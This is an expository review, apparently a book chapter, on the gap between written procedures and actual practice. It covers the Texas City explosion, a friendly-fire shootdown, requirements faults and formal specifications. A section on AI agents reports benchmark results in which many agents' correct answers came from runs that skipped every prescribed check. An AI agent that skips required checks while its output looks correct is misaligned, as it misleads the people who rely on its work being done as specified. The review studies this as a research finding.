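Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Where Two Ends Meet*, found that operators and other stakeholders at a petrochemical company disagreed about how operators use procedures, when procedures help, and why operators don't ask for amendments. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, put similar questions to 26 procedure users at one chemical site and 13 administrators at several sites of the same company. The administrators included four technical advisers, three site logistics leaders and two health and safety technicians. They gave these reasons for deviations:

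| Reason | Administrators (of 13) | Users (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, layout and other surroundings | 8 | 4 |
| The organisation | 3 | 5 |
| The work group | 0 | 7 |
| The task | 5 | 18 |
| The individual | 12 | 20 |
| Unintentional error | 5 | 0 |

Administrators often blamed complacency or overconfidence, while users said they knew a better way to do the job. Seven users mentioned the influence of colleagues, trainers or direct supervisors, which no administrator brought up. An engineer who interviewed only administrators might conclude that deviations were personal lapses and miss a method that a whole crew shared. Users' accounts are also incomplete, because users cannot report slips they did not notice.

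The two groups also estimated how often users deviated. The table sets their answers beside the other available rates:

| Source | Measure | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Filmed steps that differed from the procedure | 32.9% | 1,422 steps by 14 operators |
| Mendoza and colleagues | Users' average estimate of their own deviation | 30.8% | 26 users |
| Mendoza and colleagues | Administrators' average estimate of users' deviation | 19.8% | 13 administrators |
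| Mendoza and colleagues | Estimate by administrators who relied on error reports | 5% | 3 administrators |
| Peres and colleagues | Workers who said they deviated at all | 61% | 18 workers |

The users' average was 11 points higher than the administrators', but individual answers in both groups ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, so the gap has a standard error of about 9 points and could easily be due to chance. The low estimates based on error reports are more worrying, because such reports contain only the deviations that somebody noticed and recorded. An engineer who relied on them might believe that the manual described the work almost completely.

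The users' estimate is close to the filmed rate, but this may be a coincidence. Mendoza and colleagues asked users for a percentage of time and counted not using the procedure as a deviation. The filmed rate is a percentage of steps, and a worker can perform every step correctly without opening the procedure.

### What the comparison misses

The operators in the filling study knew they were on camera, and the plant's management had helped to recruit them, so they may have avoided practices they thought would get them into trouble. Uncommon practices may also be missing from the 40 filmed procedures. A workaround that operators use in one filling in a hundred has about a 67 per cent chance of appearing in none of them.

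A hard-hat camera also records actions better than judgements. If an operator listens to a pump, decides that it sounds normal and carries on, the film shows a step that matches the procedure. The operator's unwritten rule about when to stop would be visible on film only if the pump sounded wrong.

Some tasks have no written procedure to compare with what workers do. Five of the 17 workers who answered the question told Peres and colleagues that very few of their tasks had one. At one chemical plant, the company regarded its procedures as a competitive advantage and kept them in a locked cabinet, so workers had to ask the supervisor to fetch any they wanted to read.

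An exact match between practice and procedure does not show that the written step is correct. Some workers told Peres and colleagues that following the procedure protected them from blame, even if they knew it was wrong, so everyone may follow a step that they would have advised an engineer to change.

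## Accident investigations and the case for keeping to the rules

The operators who were filmed filling rail cars and trucks finished every task, although about a third of their steps differed from the procedure. Operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had also started up one unit 18 times in five years without an explosion, almost always outside the written limits. The next start-up, on 23 March 2005, led to an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180.

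### The start-up at Texas City

The unit had a tower 52 metres tall that split a flammable liquid called raffinate into a light part and a heavy part. The heavy part collected at the bottom, where a pump sent it through a furnace that heated the tower. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the start-up procedure required the crew to:

1. check the instruments, alarms and staffing;
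2. fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50 per cent, which meant about 2 metres of liquid;
3. set the outlet valve to automatic, with a target of 50 per cent, so that heavy raffinate flowed out to storage;
4. heat the tower to 135°C, by no more than 28°C an hour.

The crews departed from all four. A supervisor initialled the instrument and alarm checks as complete, although technicians had not tested most of the alarms. Operators had reported that the level transmitter needed repair, but supervisors had postponed the work until after the start-up. The night crew filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 per cent, close to its upper limit of 2.7 metres, when the real level was about 4 metres. One high-level alarm came on and stayed on, and a second, independent alarm failed to sound. The operator who had filled the tower did not mark off the completed steps and went home before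 the shift ended, so the day crew had little information beyond a one-line log entry.

At a meeting that morning, the shift director understood that the unit would not be started, because the storage tanks were thought to be full. Nobody told the crew. After a rushed exchange by phone and radio about which tanks to use, the control board operator believed that heavy raffinate should not go to storage, and closed the outlet valve. For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower while almost none flowed out.

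| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter was wrongly calibrated, and its reading fell as the tower filled. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the reading looked right. A glass gauge for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. The control system displayed the flows into and out of the unit on different screens.

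At 12:42 the operator began to open the outlet valve. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top into a vapour pipe, and the relief valves opened. In six minutes they released about 196,000 litres into a disposal system whose stack opened straight to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour caught fire.

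### Eighteen start-ups without an explosion

Computer records of the 19 start-ups, including the last, show that overfilling was normal. The level rose beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of them, and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The high-level alarm came on 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours in total, compared with nine times and about five hours for the low-level alarm. The pressure passed its alarm limit in 14 start-ups. Only one start-up stayed within the limits for both level and pressure.

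The operators had a good reason for keeping the level high. Early in a start-up the level swung sharply, and the procedure had no instructions for handling this. If the level fell too far, the pump could lose its flow to the furnace. The furnace would then shut down and stop the start-up, and its tubes might overheat. Operators therefore filled the tower well above 50 per cent and often worked the outlet valve by hand.

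A low level caused trouble quickly, and everyone could see the cause. A high level had caused no trouble that the operators recognised, apart from an alarm they had learned to expect. Experience had therefore taught them about one danger and not the other. The operator at the board could not recall a start-up with a level as low as 50 per cent, and believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. An engineer who had interviewed this operator the day before might have written down the environment assumption

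**G** ( reading < 100% → level < 2.7 m )

At 1:04 p.m. the reading was 78 per cent and the level was 48 metres.

The 14 earlier start-ups with an overfilled tower were weak evidence of safety, just as ten successes in ten tries are weak evidence that a control-room trick is safe. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the 14 start-ups were still compatible with a chance of disaster of nearly one in five per start-up.

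The written step would have worked better with the faulty transmitter. The reading was still 78 per cent at 1:04, so a valve on automatic with a target of 50 per cent would presumably have kept letting liquid out, even if nobody knew about the fault. Operators cannot easily learn from experience that a rule has this kind of value, because it matters only when something else breaks.

The procedure was still poor. It did not explain why a closed outlet valve was dangerous or how to resume a start-up that another crew had interrupted. It also did not require operators to compare the flow in with the flow out. About 2,500 barrels entered the tower in three hours, at a rate of 20,000 barrels a day. The outlet meter wrongly showed a flow of about 4,100 barrels a day, but even with that error, the comparison would have shown about 2,000 barrels unaccounted for. Managers nevertheless certified the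 procedure as up to date every year.

BP said that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) lists the start-up procedures and the "application of knowledge and skills" among the four critical factors that BP's investigators identified. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board acknowledged the operators' errors but put more weight on managers, who had tolerated departures from the procedures and had not reviewed the records. These positions are compatible, and an engineer writing a specification does not need to apportion blame, because on either account the crew's usual way of starting the unit was dangerous.

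### How practice drifts away from a rule

At Texas City, one crew's habit became dangerous when an instrument failed. Habits that work well within two separate groups can also become dangerous when the groups meet. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, explain that a written order required fighters to search the zone before any allied aircraft entered it. The helicopters flew so often to a town just inside the zone that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The pilots therefore relied on the assumption

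**G** ( ¬zone searched → ¬friendly aircraft in zone )

which the order made true and the exception made false.

The helicopters also kept using the radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone, as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The order listed several types of aircraft for which fighter pilots had to switch off the anti-jamming mode when speaking to them, but it omitted Black Hawks. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown.

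The fighter pilots did not follow their own rules either. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired without waiting for the airborne commander's approval, which the rules required. Briefings had simplified the rules, and some pilots did not know the details.

Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the shootdown, calls this process practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in the safety magazine ISHN). Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, explains how it happens. People write rules for the worst case, in which everything depends on everything else. On most days there is time to recover from a mistake, so the rules seem excessive and people relax them. When nothing goes wrong, the relaxed version becomes the new standard, and people then relax that a little further.

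The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and called it the normalisation of deviance. People inside the organisation do not feel they are breaking a rule, because they are doing what competent colleagues do. They may therefore report no violations when an interviewer asks about them.

Drift is only one explanation of the shootdown. Leveson and colleagues put more weight on senior commanders, who allowed exceptions without coordinating them. Investigators found more than 130 mistakes, enough to support several accounts. The fighter pilots testified while facing possible charges of negligent homicide.

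### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing paradigms. In the first, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that experts impose on operators, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, operators are the experts, rules are local and changeable, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to circumstances.

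Treating rules as limits makes most sense where a rule contains knowledge that its users cannot get from their own work. Other people may also depend on the rule being followed. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending The Rules*, point out that someone who breaks a rule nearly always assumes that everyone else will do the right thing. They summarise the danger as "violation + error", meaning that the violation uses up the safety margin and somebody's ordinary slip then causes the accident. At Texas City, the habit of overfilling removed the operators' means of knowing the level, and a faulty transmitter and a muddled instruction then led to the accident.

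The case for adaptation begins with rules that workers cannot follow. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, James Reason describes British railway workers who coupled wagons by hand. The rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. The workers had to break the rule to do the job, and some died between the buffers each year. Reason argues that rule books tend to develop this way because each accident leads to a new prohibition while the work stays the same.

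Following a rule can also be fatal. When the *Piper Alpha* oil platform caught fire in the North Sea, most of the crew tried to gather in the accommodation area, as their training required. Hudson and colleagues report that most of those who complied died, and that the survivors were those who disobeyed and jumped. They also give the more ordinary example of a valve test with the instruction "Open and close the valve". The writer meant a quick check that would leave the valve open, as it was before the test. People often leave it closed, and a controller built from the instruction would always do so.

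Dekker argues that these cases put operators in a double bind. They may be blamed for failing to adapt a procedure when the situation requires it, or for adapting it wrongly. Pressure to comply makes people wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, which leads to fewer bad adaptations but more that come too late. Dekker wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people to judge when to adapt, though he concedes that it is still unclear how to teach this.

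In part 2 of *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose a way to combine the paradigms. It keeps rules but centres the system on monitoring and changing them. The people who follow the rules help to write them and keep them up to date through regular discussion with their supervisors, who bring in technical, safety and legal experts. At Texas City, the engineers could have learned from such discussions about the swings in level, and the operators about the danger of a full tower.

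Hale and Borys offered this as a framework to be tested in the field, and Texas City is a reason for caution. The refinery's policy already required a hazard analysis before anyone changed a start-up procedure, but managers let operators and supervisors mark steps "not applicable" and carry on without one.

Even a capable team can adapt its practice informally without this kind of check. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron about how they dealt with conflicting goals. Members shared useful routines, some of which broke no rule. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested the routines for new risks. They favour giving operators' expertise more weight, and attribute the secrecy around the routines partly to the top-down approach. But an untested routine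 may still be unsafe once it is in the open.

### Why people break rules

An engineer needs to know why people break rules, because violations caused mainly by laziness could mostly be ignored. Hudson and colleagues tested the laziness explanation on 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea. Four factors explained 64 per cent of the variation in how much people broke rules: expecting that the job would require it, confidence in their own skill, seeing opportunities for a shortcut, and poor planning of the work. A model based on supervision and punishment explained only 20 per cent.

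Supervision may still be useful despite these figures. Hudson and colleagues say that the companies studied already supervised people closely, so more supervision would add little. The largest factors are also close to what they are meant to explain, since someone who often breaks rules will naturally expect to break them again. Still, the results suggest that most violations are attempts to get the work done, and so may point to a fault in the procedure or the plan.

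Some of these methods are written down. Reason cites a survey of a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, in which 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used informal procedures. Workers in many industries record such procedures in "black books", which they guard closely and pass on to newcomers. An engineer who got hold of one would have a much better record of practice than the manual, but no assurance that the methods in it were safe.

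Iszatt-White's *Catching them at it* (2007) gives some guidance on when to trust workers' experience. She observed British road maintenance crews and found them good at watching for dangers that no rule could control, such as a car swerving into the roadworks. While one man used a noisy saw to repair potholes, his colleague watched the traffic and pulled him out of the way of a lorry. The crews were much worse at judging harm that builds up slowly. Men who used vibrating tools told her they had done so for 20 years without a problem, although everyone seemed to know somebody with vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition.

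One foreman knew the exposure limits but ignored them to bring a tree-clearing contract back on schedule, and developed the condition himself. His managers had praised the progress without asking how one chainsaw operator could achieve it. The crews' daily timesheets would not have shown such overexposure, because workers estimated their hours afterwards to fit the limits.

Iszatt-White's access was restricted, and the men she observed apologised for swearing in front of her, so they may have hidden other practices. But her distinction also fits the Texas City refinery accident, where operators knew the danger of a low liquid level but not of a high one.

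People's own explanations for breaking rules also need to be treated with care. Busby and Iszatt-White argue in *Rationalizing Violation* that people giving such explanations are partly restoring a sense of order and presenting themselves as reasonable. An operator may sincerely state a purpose that took shape only after the event.

### Judging a practice by its accidents

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes earlier departures from procedure look like obvious causes. They also start with cases that ended in accidents. Dekker points out that departures may be just as common before safe outcomes. If so, investigators learn little from finding a violation before an accident, because they could also have found one on an ordinary day.

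Texas City is unusual because investigators recovered the records of the uneventful start-ups as well:

| | Explosion | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Level went above the transmitter's range | 1 | 14 |
| Level stayed within the range | 0 | 4 |

Even if overfilling had played no part in the explosion, there would have been a 79 per cent chance of the explosion happening during one of the 15 overfilled start-ups. The counts are therefore very weak evidence against the practice. The case against overfilling is that once the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, operators could not readily tell how much was in the tower.

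Such comparisons are rare because organisations seldom investigate a departure from procedure that ends well. BP had investigated none of the 18 earlier start-ups, although in two of them the pressure had probably opened the relief valves. The evidence for breaking rules is selective too. Accounts of escaping from *Piper Alpha* come only from people whose choices worked. The simulator experiments in which crews that followed procedures strictly did worse used emergencies that the procedures fitted badly.

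A survey of 1,656 drivers, cited by Hudson and colleagues, avoids part of this problem because it did not start from accidents. Drivers who reported more deliberate violations also had more accidents, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. Reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. This is some evidence that habitual rule-breaking is dangerous in general, but it relies on self-reports, and most traffic rules are simpler than a refinery's start-up procedure.

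### What to take from a recovered practice

An engineer who had worked out the Texas City practice of overfilling the tower would have found it well supported, because experienced operators used it and could explain it, and the records confirmed it. A program that learned rules from those records could have learned the same practice. None of this evidence showed whether the practice was safe. To judge that, somebody had to ask what would happen if the level kept rising.

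Ignoring the practice would also have been a mistake, because it revealed a need that the procedure did not meet reliably. The specification should have included two requirements:

**G** ( furnace lit → liquid flowing to furnace )

**G** ( level ≤ 2.7 m )

The operators' habit helped meet the first requirement but put the second at risk. The written step protected the second, but operators believed that a swing in level could make the step fail the first. A controller would have to meet both requirements, and it would have to estimate the level without depending on one transmitter, such as by comparing the flow in with the flow out. If no way of working the valve could meet both requirements, the engineers would have to change the equipment.

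Before allowing an exception to a rule, an engineer also has to find out who else assumes that everyone follows it, including people who never see the practice. The helicopter crews found their early flights convenient and had official approval for them, but nothing in their own work showed that fighter pilots were relying on the zone being empty.

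## Software and AI agents built from written documents

Software developers have long turned written documents into code, and gaps in the documents often carry over into the software. But most known cases involve requirements that somebody misread, left vague or failed to update. There is much less evidence about practices that operators never wrote down.

### Requirements faults in spacecraft

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. West and McCluskey (2001), in *The Application of Machine Learning Tools*, give the total as 387 errors, so just over half were safety-related. They add that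 the safety-related errors often arose because developers had failed to identify or understand a requirement.

A developer who fails to identify a requirement may have overlooked it in the documents, so these counts do not measure how much the documents left out. They also exclude any errors that testing did not find.

Some requirements become apparent only once a system is in use. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after launch because of unexpected events. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), they argue that engineers working on complicated or highly interactive systems keep discovering requirements after deployment. A specification for a plant controller would probably need similar revisions.

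### A formal model of Atlantic air traffic

Controllers at Prestwick in Scotland and Shannon in Ireland manage air traffic over the eastern North Atlantic. They compare the planned paths of aircraft and change a plan if two aircraft would come too close. Britain's air traffic service was replacing the software that helps controllers do this, and wanted an exact statement of when two planned flights conflict.

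McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues (1995), in *A Requirements Capture Method*, describe how they wrote one. They took most of the rules from the controllers' manual. They also used the design documents of the existing software, and interviewed air traffic staff for background knowledge. They wrote the rules in first-order logic, a language for statements about objects and how they are related. One rule, in simplified form, sets the largest vertical gap:

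minimum vertical gap = 4,000 ft ↔ ( at least one aircraft supersonic ∧ both above 43,000 ft )

McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues (1996) report in *The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements* that by the end of the project the model had more than 1,000 statements, including facts about aircraft types and airfields.

The model covered only one part of a controller's job, determining whether two planned flights conflict. It did not represent what controllers and pilots believe or do, and the researchers left finding a new route for a later stage. These limits made the project manageable, but they excluded the work in which unwritten skill probably matters most.

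The team checked the model in five ways. A program checked the grammar of every statement. Another program ran the rules on test cases. Air traffic experts read a version in structured English. The team proved by hand that the statements were consistent. Finally, a simulator let experts enter flights and ask why the model classified them as in conflict.

At every meeting the experts found errors and omissions, some of them serious. The consistency proof exposed only one error, and the test cases exposed few, including two about vertical separation that the experts had missed. The comparison somewhat favors the meetings, which had started earlier and had already removed many mistakes. But it was impractical for the experts to read all the statements this way, and they rarely agreed completely.

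### Checking the model against controllers' decisions

The model passed the checks that the team and the air traffic service had agreed on. In a second project, researchers compared the model with controllers' real decisions and found further faults.

If controllers have cleared two flights, the flights should not conflict. West and McCluskey therefore took a day's clearances, compared each flight with a number of flights cleared before it, and looked for pairs that the model classed as conflicts. With 500 flights and 20 comparisons for each, one day provides about 10,000 tests. They ran about 30,000 in total and traced false alarms to several causes:

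| Cause | What the researchers saw | Where the fault came from |
|---|---|---|
| Misread clause | 33 false alarms in 5,070 comparisons, which led them to the rule on how many minutes apart aircraft must be | They had misinterpreted the manual's reference to the time of the conflict check. |
| Outdated rule | 82 false alarms in about 5,000 comparisons | The required vertical gap had officially changed at some heights. |
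| Geometry (suspected) | Alarms for pairs that were only just too close | The model treated the earth as locally flat. |
| Rounding | A speed difference of 0.02 stored as 0.01999… | The translation into a computer program introduced it. |
| Invalid data | Pairs that really were in conflict | The researchers had received the wrong data. |

None of these was clearly an unwritten practice. The rule change was official, and the manual had always contained the misread clause. The model's main faults therefore came from how people had interpreted, simplified and maintained it. Real decisions still helped reveal these faults, which the earlier checks had missed.

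The geometry problem is the one most likely to reflect an unwritten practice. If controllers tolerated slight infringements, that would also have produced alarms for pairs that were only just too close. The clearances alone cannot show whether the alarms came from such a tolerance or from an error in the model's geometry, so somebody would have to ask the controllers.

The researchers also built a program that revised rules to fit the clearances. It correctly revised the outdated rule so that aircraft between 33,000 and 37,000 feet no longer needed a vertical gap of 2,000 feet. But it limited this exception to speeds between Mach 0.80 and 0.86, a condition that was not in the new rule. It added the condition because aircraft on that route commonly flew at those speeds.

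By the end of the project, the share of false alarms had fallen tenfold, to less than 0.5 per cent. But this is little evidence of how often the model made the more dangerous error of passing two flights that were too close. The researchers had almost unlimited examples of flights that controllers had cleared, but only a handful of conflicts, which experts had to invent. West and McCluskey point out that if their program had been given only false alarms to learn from, it could have eliminated them all by reducing the required distances to zero. Plant records have the same bias if they mostly show operators doing things that turned out well.

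### AI agents that follow office procedures

Many companies now use AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools to complete a task. Developers often give an agent a standard operating procedure written for employees. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) examined what such procedures leave out.

One example is a procedure for getting an employee's expense approved. It covers purchases under $250 and excludes those over $250, but does not address a purchase of exactly $250. It also instructs the employee to ask the purchasing manager, without explaining how to find out who that is. An employee would know this or ask a colleague.

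The researchers filled such gaps in stages:

1. A language model turned the procedure into a "skill", a detailed set of instructions that an agent can carry out.
2. A second check looked for missing starting conditions, inputs, steps, outputs and error handling.
3. A developer corrected the skill. In the expense example, the developer added an instruction to look up the manager's email address in the personnel system.
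4. The system compared the two versions to extract what the developer had added. It suggested putting business rules into the procedure and kept technical details in a separate file.
5. The language model generated the skill again from the new procedure and the file, and the researchers compared the result with the developer's version.

In the first three workflows, the original procedures had 21, 32 and 44 lines. The revised procedures and separate files together came to about 446, 498 and 380 lines, so the originals were 5 to 12 per cent as long. Much of the additional text was technical detail that a person would not need, but some of it covered who approves an expense when the usual manager is away and what happens when interviewers disagree about a job candidate.

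The main result of the later, larger test is a language model's judgement of whether the regenerated skills for eight workflows did the same as the developer's versions. The model found them equivalent in 12 per cent of cases when it compared them without further context, 29 per cent when it also received the recovered knowledge, and 58 per cent when it received both that knowledge and some labels from an earlier stage of the process. The increase came from giving the model more information, so it does not show that agents did the work any better.

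The researchers also had no real workplace to compare the skills with. They adapted the eight workflows from examples on the job website Indeed and used the developer's corrected skills as the standard. The experiment can therefore show whether the method preserves what a developer added, but not whether the developer knew what experienced staff do.

Nakayama and colleagues identify a further problem with updating a skill. If the company raises its limit to $300 and someone regenerates the skill from the new procedure, the developer's earlier corrections disappear. In tests with three kinds of revision, the separately stored knowledge already covered 79.5 per cent of the new gaps. Engineers at a plant who add an operator's knowledge directly to a formal specification could lose it in the same way at the next update.

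### Incomplete procedures and skipped steps

An agent may fail because its procedure is incomplete or because it does not follow a complete one. More capable models should follow procedures better, but they cannot deduce a fact that only an operator knows. They may still notice that the fact is missing and ask for it.

*SOP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that human experts wrote for fields such as healthcare, logistics and finance. Agents use simulated tools, and each task has a known correct answer. In the original tests, the best scores ranged from 57 per cent on checking business customers to 100 per cent on patient intake. Claude 4 Opus, which is now an old model, had the highest average, at 73.8 per cent.

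Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran newer models on the benchmark in July and August 2026. They first varied the procedure while keeping the model the same. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 61 per cent of tasks correctly with the original text, and adding a list of the tools barely improved the score. The score rose to 83 per cent when they rewrote the procedures to specify the exact tool for each step, the decision thresholds and how to handle unusual cases, using words such as MUST for requirements.

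Inserting words such as MUST had made almost no difference in early experiments, so the gain seems to have come mainly from the added detail. This is the clearest evidence that agents inherit gaps from documents. However, the researchers had corrected some of the rewritten procedures using tasks that were also in the final test, so part of the gain may be specific to those tasks.

They then gave the rewritten procedures to four models in two ways. In one, the agent received the whole text at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report that it had finished that step. The researchers counted an answer as "grounded" if it was correct and the agent had used at least half of the expected tools.

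| Model | Grounded answers, whole text | Grounded answers, step by step | Runs with at least half the tools, whole text | Runs with at least half the tools, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0% | 67.5% | 76% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 79.0% | 86% | 97% |
| GLM 5 | 84.8% | 82.0% | 92% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5% | 83.8% | 95% | 99% |

The smallest model, Ministral, often failed to follow the full text and improved when it received one step at a time. The other three had less difficulty with the full text and gained little or no accuracy from receiving single steps. All four have openly available weights, so these scores do not show what the strongest proprietary models can do.

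In the task of checking business customers, 31 to 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped all the prescribed checks. A test based only on answers would have passed those runs. Similarly, a plant controller that skipped a check would look as reliable as one that performed it, until a situation arose in which the check was needed.

Releasing one step at a time greatly reduced this, but it also made agents more vulnerable to mistakes in the procedure. In a customer service task, two steps contained decisions in the wrong order, so agents escalated cases they should have marked as resolved. In a pilot test, agents given one step at a time scored 14 points lower than those given the whole text. An AI program used the records of the failed steps to correct the order in under a minute, and the difference fell to 4 points. Like the agents with the whole text, the nuclear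 crews who noticed a wrong branch in their emergency procedure could look beyond the current step.

A faulty tool caused a similar problem. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task because its barcode checker did not compare the right values, so an agent that followed the procedure faithfully would be wrong in 41 per cent of cases. Agents scored higher by avoiding the tool, so a low score can mean that an agent did exactly as instructed.

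The measure of compliance is also rather loose, because an agent can use only half the tools, in the wrong order, and still count as compliant. When the researchers required every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 complied less often when given the text step by step than when given it all at once. For some tasks, however, the researchers could not establish which tools were necessary.

### Four gaps in organisational rules

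Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations often give an AI system the rule for normal cases but not the knowledge that experienced staff use to apply it. They divide what is missing into four gaps. Their examples of the first three come from customer service, and cases from nuclear control rooms fit the same categories:

| Gap | What is missing | Customer service | Control room |
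|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the rule stops working | Staff should sympathise with an upset customer, but this annoys one who only wants to know the refund amount. | Operators should reduce the pressure to 80 bar, but not if the water would boil. |
| Runtime value | The present value of something known to matter | Does this customer want sympathy or a refund? | Is the steam pressure falling faster than the cooling can explain? |
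| Responsibility | Who must find out that value | "Complex cases" go to a person, but nobody has defined "complex". | Who checks that a boiler is ready after maintenance staff close the permit? |
| Learning | What a failure should change | The company forbids too much sympathy and never asks what the customer wanted. | Operators pass on a trick for lowering the pressure, but the procedure stays the same. |

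To close the boundary gap, Li and Zhao recommend collecting concrete failures and asking what changed between a case where the rule worked and one where it did not. Negating the rule is not enough. Negating "sympathise if the customer is upset" yields only the case in which the customer is not upset, but the complaint about the refund introduces a new variable, what the customer wants.

A system also needs to distinguish a known exception from a missing fact. A controller that records only whether a rule's condition holds will respond the same way to "the cooling does not explain the fall in pressure" and "nobody knows whether it does", although the first may call for an emergency response and the second for another measurement. A specification can separate the two by including "unknown" as a possible value and stating who or what must resolve it.

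It is hard to know when the list of relevant variables is complete. Li and Zhao give a formula that applies only when cases are independent and conditions do not change. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new variable, the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*T*), with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 such cases, the limit is about 1 per cent.

The formula fails if workers stop reporting problems, because the list then appears complete. A permanent record of failures could itself discourage reporting, since workers may say less if they fear managers can trace an incident to them. The same fear kept some of the nuclear operators' shortcuts out of official discussion.

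Li and Zhao offer hypotheses but no measurements of their own. They cite a study of a hospital where several AI tools tested well but disappointed the organisation, until managers recognised that experts' practical know-how went beyond the formally recorded answers. The four gaps are a useful checklist for reviewing a specification, but nobody has yet shown that using them makes an AI system safer.

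### The missing comparison for a plant

The nearest example from a power station is van Lamsweerde and Letier's formal specification of a reactor's emergency water injection. They started from a written description, looked for words that expressed goals, and asked why each goal mattered and how the system could achieve it. They made assumptions about how operators use the buttons that block and restore the injection, but did not compare these with what operators at a real plant did.

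None of these projects compared a formal specification of a physical plant before and after engineers added operators' unwritten practice, and such a comparison may not exist. The air traffic project came closest, because it tested a formal model against the decisions of working controllers. But its model covered planned flight paths, and most of the faults it exposed were not omissions of unwritten practice. The agent studies measured the effect of adding missing details, but in simulated office work.

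The office results may not transfer directly to plants. A company chooses its spending limits, so an agent can learn a missing one only from a person or a record. In a plant, a good physical model may reveal that an action is missing even if no operator mentions it. But the benchmark's simulated tools return prepared answers, while real valves stick and instruments drift. An agent that does well on a complete office procedure has not shown that it can handle such faults.

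The question is becoming more pressing because language models can now draft formal specifications from documents. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want engineers to check that such drafts have correct syntax and consistent types, contain no conflicting rules and link back to the stated requirements. They also want engineers to compare the drafts with how the system behaves. A draft could pass the other checks and still omit a practice that no document mentions. The comparison could reveal the omission, but only if the observations include a situation where operators use the practice.

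## Interviews as a way to recover unwritten knowledge

In the year after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, researchers watched crews handle simulated faults in a full-scope training simulator. In several runs, one operator walked over to the reactor displays, and the researchers could not tell how he knew to check them. When they asked the operators what had prompted them to look, they got only vague answers.

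The prompt turned out to be the clicking of mechanical counters on the panel. The counters showed the positions of the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and clicked as the rods moved. An experienced operator could tell from a change in the clicking that something was happening in the reactor.

Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods describe a similar skill in *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*. Each flight controller typically listened to at least four audio channels at once while working on one of the shuttle's systems. Controllers followed most of this talk without concentrating on it, and turned their attention to a channel when something on it did not fit their expectations. When interviewed in quiet periods, they could explain which channels they monitored, why, and when they were supposed to speak. They would probably have found it much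 harder to list everything that could make a remark sound wrong.

An AI controller could read the rod positions directly instead of listening for the clicks. But its designers would still need to know that unexpected rod movement is a reason to check the reactor, and how much movement warrants a check. Asking the operators directly did not reveal even the first fact. Some interview methods try to do better by tying every question to a particular event.

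### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, while studying how fire commanders make decisions. It is a form of cognitive task analysis, the family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, goals and judgements behind skilled work. The interviewer asks about one real incident, because people who are asked what they usually do tend to recite the general rule. The interview often lasts about two hours and goes over the incident several times:

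1. Choose an incident. It should be out of the ordinary, and the operator's own decisions should have affected the result. The operator first tells the story without interruption.
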